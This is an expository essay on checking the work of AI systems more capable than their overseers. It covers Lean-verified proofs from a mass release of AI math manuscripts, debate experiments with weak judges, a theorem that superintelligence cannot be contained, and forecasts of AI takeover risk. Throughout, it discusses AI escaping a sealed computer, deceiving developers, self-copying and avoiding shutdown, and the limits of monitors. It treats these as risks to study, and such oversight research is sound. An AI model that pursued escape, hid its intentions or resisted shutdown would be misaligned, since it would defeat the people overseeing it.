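Mathematicians had known for decades that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was not prime, but nobody had found its factors. In October 1903, at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which is that number. He reportedly said later that the search had taken him "three years of Sundays", but his audience could confirm the answer in minutes, without trusting him or knowing how he had found it.

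AI models also seem to be better at checking solutions than at finding them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five models on difficult programming problems or logic puzzles. The models solved 60% to 74% of them, and correctly judged whether a proposed solution was right 76% to 91% of the time. This gap is smaller than Cole's. A judge who approved all of these models' solutions without reading them would also be right 60% to 74% of the time.

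A claim is easy to check when it concerns one thing that anyone can work through, such as a multiplication. It is harder to check that a program has no security holes, because that claim covers everything an attacker might try. A programmer may be able to confirm a reported hole quickly, but years of finding none don't prove that none exists. The claim that a plan will do no harm is of the same sort, so a plan can be easy to check for success and very hard to check for safety.

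### 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open problems in mathematics, written largely by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results, which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems it published on and special cases of another 27%. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

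In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published two weeks earlier, OpenAI admitted that the pace of the model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians. But whether a proof is valid does not depend on whether anyone predicted it.

For many of the results, OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language in which the author writes out every step so fully that a computer can check it. Lean rejects a faulty proof even if it sounds confident and its author is much cleverer than the person running the check. This is about as close as anyone has come to controlling the use of work they could not have predicted or produced.

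Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. If that share applies to the 372 problems, computers had fully checked about 156 results but not the other 216. In August OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems, and its model had formalised all ten in Lean, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On that estimate, the number of results with a checked proof grew about fifteenfold between the two releases, but checking still fell behind, as the number without one rose from zero to more than 200.

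Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in. For natural numbers, for example, Lean treats 3 minus 5 as 0, so a careless translation into Lean can turn a hard claim into an easy or meaningless one. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed four days after the release that the formal statements matched the original problems. A person still has to check this, but reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than checking the whole proof.

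Human readers have to check the results that lack Lean proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level.

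Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the mistake, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The Infobae article also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

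Few people are available to read the manuscripts, and someone who needed a week for each would take nearly fourteen years to read them all. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Some of the writing makes the results harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The mathematician also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". That may be right, but people also need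 to check an AI's doubts about a proof.

OpenAI's confidence in a proof has not reliably shown that the proof is correct. In February it tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. It thought at least five of its proofs were probably right, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, but it had also been confident about one that turned out to be wrong.

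Mathematicians can leave a result unchecked for years because a false theorem does little damage until somebody relies on it. OpenAI could withdraw three papers overnight, but a company that has already rebuilt its factory on an AI's advice can't reverse that as quickly.

### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

Most questions people would want to ask an advanced AI have no proof that a computer could check. The AI would answer with an argument in ordinary language, and Hackenburg's experiments showed how well an AI can argue. One proposal is a debate in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Supporters hope that the truth is easier to defend than a lie when an equally able opponent is looking for mistakes.

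Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 human judges who were not experts in the subjects. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

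Each judge chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, with three turns each of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, a single copy argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions. It argued each side in separate runs, so a judge who always believed it would have been right about half the time.

| What the judges had to go on | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
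|---|---|---|
| A single AI adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| A debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| A debate, with a majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The improvement after a debate is unlikely to be chance, but it is less impressive than it looks. The judges started below 50%, so if they had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer, their score would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 afterwards. In a group that small, guessing could easily produce 53 correct answers.

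Voting gives stronger evidence, because 65% is harder to explain by luck. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes afterwards from individual answers. When judges discussed the debate in groups, the discussion itself added nothing. Confidence was also informative. In the pooled data, judges who were at least 85% sure after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of the judges were that sure.

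Reading the debates did not reliably help weaker AI models as judges. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may have been chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. So companies that want AI to supervise AI because people are too slow can't assume that debate will make up for a weak supervisor.

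Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic can help a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions. One AI proposed a solution, a second copy of that AI agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model decided whether it was correct. In one pairing, the stronger model solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles on its own and the judge only 12.5%. Adding the critic improved the judges' scores in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a 0–100 scale that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that a one-sided explanation had made convincing.

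The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. In those, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A single objection from the critic helped as much as a full exchange of speeches.

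Debate may not be the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debates with conversations in which two AI advisers tried to resolve their differences step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative conversations, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

All these researchers could score their judges because somebody already knew the right answers. If a system had overtaken every expert, nobody could do that, and people would have to hope that a method tested across a modest gap in ability still worked across a large one. Elasky and colleagues describe discouraging evidence from Engels and colleagues, who used games to compare four kinds of oversight. Debate worked best for a given difference in Elo rating, but every kind worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

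### Late effects and missing facts

In 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley inhaled a new refrigerant in front of chemists and blew out a candle with it. He wanted to show that the gas, later sold as Freon, was neither poisonous nor flammable, and he was right. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that such gases would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

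Midgley's audience could have tested the gas for another year without finding the problem. No chemist had yet discovered that chlorine could destroy the ozone layer, and the damage was decades away.

Either difficulty is enough to make a check fail. An economist may understand how a pension scheme works and still have to wait thirty years to learn whether it was good. This delay also makes training harder. Developers can run a model's code within minutes and reward the model if the code works, but they can't wait thirty years to reward a pension plan. They have to reward the plans that experts like today, which may teach the model to please experts.

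When the checker lacks a fact, more time may not help. In the extreme case, called strong cognitive uncontainability, people could study a winning plan and not recognise it. Milder versions have already appeared in experiments. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes that human judges made with a single AI adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A second AI could supply the evidence, but only if it knew the missing fact and its training had given it a reason to mention it.

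People could refuse to carry out any plan they didn't fully understand. That would keep them in control of a great deal, but they would give up whatever only a more capable planner could offer, and a competitor might be less careful. This rule would not have stopped Freon, because the people who approved it thought they fully understood it.

### The theorem about containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, claim that people could not reliably contain a superintelligence even in principle. They define containment as stopping a machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and letting it act otherwise. This requires a way to tell harmful programs from harmless ones, and they prove that no procedure can do this for every program.

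The proof starts from the halting problem, which Turing studied in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and he asked whether one procedure could always tell which would happen. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it will run forever. Either prediction would be wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

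Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would also solve the halting problem.

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm could tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and assume that T can't affect the outside world while it runs.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, once T has stopped, does something that harms people.
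4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Harm could therefore tell whether T stops, by examining HaltHarm. Since no procedure can do that for every T and I, Harm can't exist.

For example, T could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that no such number exists. If he was right, HaltHarm would search forever and hurt nobody. A perfect detector would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture before it could classify this program as safe.

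The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a detector that classifies "every" program correctly. Yampolskiy's proof depended on the word "all" in the same way. The theorem doesn't rule out an inspector who approves only the programs she can prove harmless and rejects the rest. She could reject the Goldbach program without any number theory, because she would see the harmful instruction at the end. She would also reject many harmless programs, so her usefulness would depend on how many valuable ones she could still approve.

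Programmers can make a program's behaviour easier to predict, because they choose which program to write. Anyone can see that a program that only counts to ten will stop. Engineers who need certainty can limit how often each loop repeats, avoid constructions that are hard to analyse, and write a proof alongside the program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already verify restricted programs of this kind for uses such as train scheduling. A similar theorem shows that no general procedure can decide which mathematical statements have proofs, but software such as Lean can still check a proof that somebody supplies.

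One of the paper's examples now supports the opposite view. The paper illustrated how hard tiny programs are to predict with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most that a very simple machine with a given number of internal states can write before it stops. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 five-state machines would never stop, but could not prove it. In 2024, a group of volunteers settled every remaining case and checked the whole proof by computer. They had no general procedure and used different arguments for different families of machines.

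The theorem also applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. This is no help in practice, because even 300 bits of memory can be in more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted programs would be useless for the work people want from a superintelligence, such as dealing with epidemics and poverty. They argue that such a machine would take in the state of the whole world and need a fully general programming language. They are right that nobody can verify anything so complicated today, but that is a judgement about engineering, which the theorem doesn't establish. A fully general language doesn't necessarily make a program harder to verify, and the program that counts to ten, for example, is just as easy to verify in one.

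A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to write down what the proof should show. The theorem assumes a program with an explicit instruction to harm humans, but real harm usually depends on what other people do next. Engineers can prove that a program never opens a valve beyond a certain point, but not that it will never hurt anyone, because they have no exact definition of hurting someone. Even the proof about the valve depends on the hardware behaving as they assume. A proof that a program receives nothing over a network would not cover a circuit that picks up radio waves, as Bird and Layzell's did.

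## How unknown strategies should change the estimated risk

A list of dangers can have the same gap as a proof that ignores radio waves, because it covers only what its author thought to include. Someone who adds up the routes to catastrophe that people can name, such as an engineered disease or a takeover of military drones, has estimated only part of the risk. The whole is

P(catastrophe) = P(named) + P(unnamed and not named)

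The first term is the chance that at least one listed route leads to catastrophe. The second is the chance that only unlisted routes do.

The words "and not named" prevent double counting. Suppose the named routes would succeed 10% of the time, and the unnamed routes would too. If the two are independent, both succeed in 1% of cases, so the total is 19%. But a machine that could build an unheard-of weapon would probably also be good at hacking, so both would succeed more often than that, and the total would be below 19%. If the successes overlapped completely, the unnamed routes would add nothing. Unnamed routes add least to the estimate of someone who already thinks, as Karnofsky does, that hostile machines could win by familiar methods.

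### A search that finds nothing

Suppose a company's safety team spends a month looking for a way a new AI model could escape from a sealed computer, and finds none. Before the search, their manager thought there was a 50% chance that one existed. How far her estimate should fall depends on how likely the team was to find a way out if there was one.

If 100 of 200 such computers have a way out, a team that finds existing routes 30% of the time would find 30 and miss 70. It would report nothing for those 70 or for the 100 secure computers, so 41% of the 170 computers with no reported route would have a way out. A team that finds 95% of existing routes would miss only five, so about 5% of the 105 computers with no reported route would have one.

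Bayes' rule describes how evidence, such as a failed search, should change a probability. If p is the probability before the search that a route exists, and d is the chance that the search would find an existing route, then after a search that finds nothing, the probability that a route exists is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Probability before the search | After an empty search that finds 30% of routes | After an empty search that finds 95% of routes |
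|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 41% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 31% |

Searching for ways an AI could escape and finding none never raises the probability that it could. It is a mistake to argue that "nobody can think of how it would escape, which shows how cunning it would be." But the failed search may lower the probability only slightly, so people who start from the same estimate and still disagree afterwards must disagree about how good humans are at finding such strategies.

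How much people can find by searching varies a great deal. Anyone can search noughts and crosses completely. People had not found the Go program KataGo's weakness to ring-shaped attacks until a computer search revealed it. In 1930 no chemist could have found that Freon would damage the ozone layer, because nobody knew that chlorine could destroy ozone.

Adding searchers helps only if they miss different things. If each of ten people had an independent 30% chance of finding a route, at least one would find it 97% of the time. But a hundred chemists in 1930 would have done no better than one, since they all lacked the same fact. A search that finds nothing is therefore weakest as evidence against the strategies that would be hardest to recognise.

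Software engineers sometimes test how well reviewers find flaws in a program by planting some and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers catch 19 out of 20, the engineers have reason to expect them to find most similar flaws. But engineers can only plant kinds of flaws that someone has thought of, so the test can't measure how well reviewers would find kinds that nobody has thought of.

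### The charge of arguing from ignorance

An argument from ignorance treats a claim as true because nobody has shown that it is false. People who worry about unforeseen strategies would make this mistake if they concluded that something will probably happen because nobody can rule it out. They can avoid it by starting with the estimate they had before anyone searched for such strategies and lowering it by as much as the failed search justifies.

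The charge is harder to answer when it concerns the starting estimate. The manager had no basis for her 50%, and the calculation can't correct a bad starting estimate. She would need evidence for it, such as how often capable agents have found new kinds of action in similar settings. The evolved radio shows that this can happen, but the incidents of 2026 provide no clear example. Such evidence supports an estimate above zero but leaves a very wide range of plausible values.

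Sceptics also argue from ignorance if they conclude that no route exists because they can't think of one. They are assuming that they would think of nearly any route that existed.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes giving two numbers instead of one when ignorance matters more than randomness. Its example is a die that definitely has a star on one side and might have one on three others. Your confidence that a star will come up could be 1/6, which counts only the side you know about. If the question is whether a star *could* come up, 4/6 is also reasonable, since it includes the three uncertain sides. CSET calls measures of this kind Belief and Plausibility.

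On this approach, unnamed routes raise the second number but not the first. Giving both numbers is more honest than giving a single precise figure. But a company still has to decide whether to release its model, and two directors who agree on both numbers may disagree about that decision.

### What people leave off their lists

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments in which people judged why a car might fail to start. They gave one group a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible causes under headings such as the battery and the fuel system. The group estimated what share of failures belonged under each heading and put about 8% under the last one, "all other problems".

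The researchers gave another group the same diagram without the headings for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. By the first group's estimates, the missing causes accounted for 39% of failures, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. Experienced mechanics also allowed too little for missing causes.

Some of this may not have been neglect. In 1988 Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued that people may move a missing cause to one of the remaining headings. For example, someone who thinks of a faulty starter motor might count it as a battery problem.

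In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation, called support theory. They argued that people judge how likely an event is from its description, so the event seems more likely when the description spells out its parts. Students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes, but when they estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%.

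People will probably give too little weight to "some way that nobody has thought of" because it describes no specific scenario. But support theory also predicts that reading a long list of ways AI could kill everyone will make the danger seem greater.

Nobody can work out from the experiments how much unnamed routes should add to the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe. Fischhoff and his colleagues removed causes they knew were real, and cars fail to start often enough for mechanics to keep count. Nobody knows whether any routes are missing from the list for AI, or how many.

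### Stories that seem too likely

Detail can also make people's estimates too high. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional analysts about the following year. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave an average estimate of 0.47% for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended.

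An invasion and a break in relations can't be more likely together than a break in relations alone, because the combination includes the break. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of rating the combination as more likely the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe even though it required another event to happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, an AI that wipes out humanity, could have the same effect by making one sequence of events seem quite likely. A reader who gives Sable's plan a 5% chance must give human extinction from any cause at least a 5% chance.

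Sceptics face a related problem when they divide a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. Six steps at 50% each give a chance of 1.6%, but only if 50% is the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. Earlier steps usually make later ones more likely. For example, a machine that has deceived its developers for a year is more likely than average to deceive them for another week. Sceptics also have to add the probabilities of other routes to the same catastrophe, because the product covers only one chain of events.

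### How much depends on the machine's aims

A brilliant strategy is dangerous only if the machine has a reason to use it. The probability can therefore be divided again. Let m be the chance that a very capable machine has aims that conflict with people's and acts on them. If that happens, let n be the chance that a named route succeeds, and u the chance that an unnamed route succeeds when the named ones fail. The risk is then

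m × [n + (1 − n) × u]

and the unnamed routes contribute m × (1 − n) × u. The table sets u at 50% to show how that contribution changes.

| Chance of conflict (m) | Chance that a named route works (n) | Risk from named routes | Added by unnamed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| 90% | 20% | 18% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 4.5% |

Unforeseen strategies should raise the risk estimate most for someone who expects conflict with AI but thinks people could block the attacks they know about. Someone who thinks conflict is 1% likely should not put the total risk above 1%, however inventive the AI is. The 1% estimate could be badly wrong, but the comparison with gorillas wouldn't help to show that.

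Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is a more realistic example. He gave his first four premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, according to Rose Hadshar's summary of risk forecasts, written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Multiplied together, these give about a 14% chance that some AI systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, perhaps more than a trillion dollars' worth. His estimate of existential catastrophe was 5%. If unforeseen strategies made it certain that such systems would cause existential catastrophe, that estimate would rise to about 14%. It could exceed 14% only if those strategies also made one of the first four premises more likely.

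A machine could also do unforeseen harm without any conflict with humans, as Freon did. That is a reason to worry about any powerful new technology, but it is a different danger from an opponent with a plan.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated threats to humanity. They worked in teams and won prizes for good explanations. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The typical superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the typical AI expert put it at 3%. For a disaster in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, their estimates were 2.13% and 12%.

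Hadshar reports that many of the arguments for a low estimate were about logistics. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Others thought a machine would have no reason to hunt down remote villagers who posed no threat to it. Another team answered that an advanced AI could develop "technologies not currently contemplated", so the difficulty of killing everyone by known means did little to show that the risk was low.

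In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that could replace human labour cheaply) would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was therefore still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed very capable AI.

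Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The best predictors tended to give lower estimates of the risk. They may have had better judgement, but superforecasters are also a small community who know how their colleagues think. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much.

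### The 22 people of 2023

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

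| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

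Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The gap between 0.12% and 20% shows that intelligent people can study the same arguments for weeks and still give estimates more than a hundredfold apart. It doesn't show how divided experts are in general, because the study chose participants who disagreed strongly.

The groups agreed much more about whether AI would become powerful than about when it would be dangerous. One question, close to the gorilla comparison, was when AI would be the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

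According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group started from the idea that a more intelligent species often drives others to extinction, as humans may have done with large mammals, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because of learning more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. This is a sensible way to use the comparison, because the number of species that survived humans matters as much as the number that died out.

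The sceptics also returned to logistics. One mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people that can be reached only by air or sea. Another estimated that about three-quarters of the people of Papua New Guinea live by subsistence in the countryside, so more than seven million people would remain if everyone else died.

Some concerned participants partly agreed. One, whom the researchers called Pascal, considered an AI that had made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years. He doubted that it could kill everyone using less than 0.1% of its resources without some radical new technology. Another, called Ume, argued that a superintelligence might use a hundred methods at once, and that a human "can't come up with that many strategies". These participants thought much of the extinction risk came from methods they couldn't describe.

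But the logistics of killing everyone matter much less if catastrophe includes a permanent loss of control. A remote city like Iqaluit could survive untouched while machines decided what happened to the rest of the planet. Many gorillas live in remote forests, but people still decide whether to build roads there.

### What could count against the argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu objected that nothing could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's story. The same is true of the claim that an unnamed route exists, because no search can rule one out. But evidence can make the claim less likely, if the people who believe it will say what would lower their estimate.

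The researchers asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A concerned participant called Yael thought this was 31.5% likely. Yael put the risk of existential catastrophe at 22.9%, and would have raised it to 30.5% if a group reached that conclusion and lowered it to 19.4% if none did.

These numbers are consistent, because the average of 30.5% and 19.4%, weighted by how likely Yael thought each answer was, is 22.9%. If one answer would raise an estimate, the other must lower it. Someone breaks this rule if they say that a misbehaving AI proves the danger and that a well-behaved one is only hiding its intentions. The possibility that an AI is hiding its intentions may justify lowering the estimate only a little after good behaviour, but not leaving it unchanged or raising it.

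The critics are right that the evidence will arrive slowly. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that even the best short-term question was expected to close only about one percentage point of a 25-point gap. He also says researchers don't know how to get good estimates of very small probabilities from people, so the difference between 0.1% and 0.4% may mean little.

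The typical sceptic gave only a 1% chance that METR would reach that conclusion by 2030 but, if it did, would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't settle the question, which requires all three abilities, but it is the kind of real demonstration that the sceptics had said would persuade them more than theory.

Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament both underestimated AI progress in at least one case. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also describes a September 2025 follow-up, which found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to the benchmark results that occurred.

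The sceptics already expected very capable AI by 2100, so forecasting progress too slowly doesn't by itself mean they underestimated the danger. But their low estimates of the risk depended partly on how long they thought AI would take to become more powerful than people. When the superforecasters assumed that general AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the probability of extinction more than quadrupled. Anyone who used their original figures today would be relying on a timetable that has already proved too slow.

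The second study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, but its forecasts date from the spring of 2023.

### Surprises that help people

Unforeseen developments may also include obstacles and defences. A sceptic called Blake put the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand, although he doubted that people would invent adequate safeguards in time. A concerned participant called Wesley couldn't see how both judgements could be right. The moderator of their call suggested that Blake gave most of the probability to a vast number of developments that nobody had thought of, and Blake accepted that this might be fair.

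Wesley asked why almost all of those developments should leave people alive. He said that if you rearranged all the atoms in the universe at random, most of the arrangements would contain no humans.

That is a poor model of the future, which begins with eight billion people who will try hard to survive. Accidents also tend to hurt whoever has the more complicated plan. A machine that needed a secret data centre, twenty bribed officials and a working weapon could fail because of a flood or an official's divorce. Blake's confidence in a complicated world makes sense if most surprises are like this.

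A machine would choose its strategies to win, so the ones people failed to foresee would favour the machine, as Deep Blue's odd pawn move did. But people would also choose their moves to win, and they would have their own AI systems to help them find unexpected defences.

An estimate that includes only one side's surprises will be wrong. For example, a machine might win 20 of 100 conflicts using familiar methods against familiar defences. If unforeseen strategies turned 10 of its 80 defeats into victories, it would win 30. If unforeseen obstacles and defences also stopped eight of the original 20 victories, it would win 22. But if they stopped 15 of those 20 and the new strategies added only five, it would win 10, half the original number.

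Unknown strategies make catastrophe more likely than the known dangers suggest only if they help an advanced AI more than they help people. They might, because the AI could search through more options and choose when to act. But people would have the advantage of controlling the buildings and the electricity, at least at first.

The risk also depends on the number of attempts. If three machines tried one after another, each with a 22% chance of success regardless of earlier results, at least one would succeed 53% of the time. But the chances probably wouldn't stay the same. If people noticed a failed attempt and worked out how it was done, they could add that method to their list and prepare for it.
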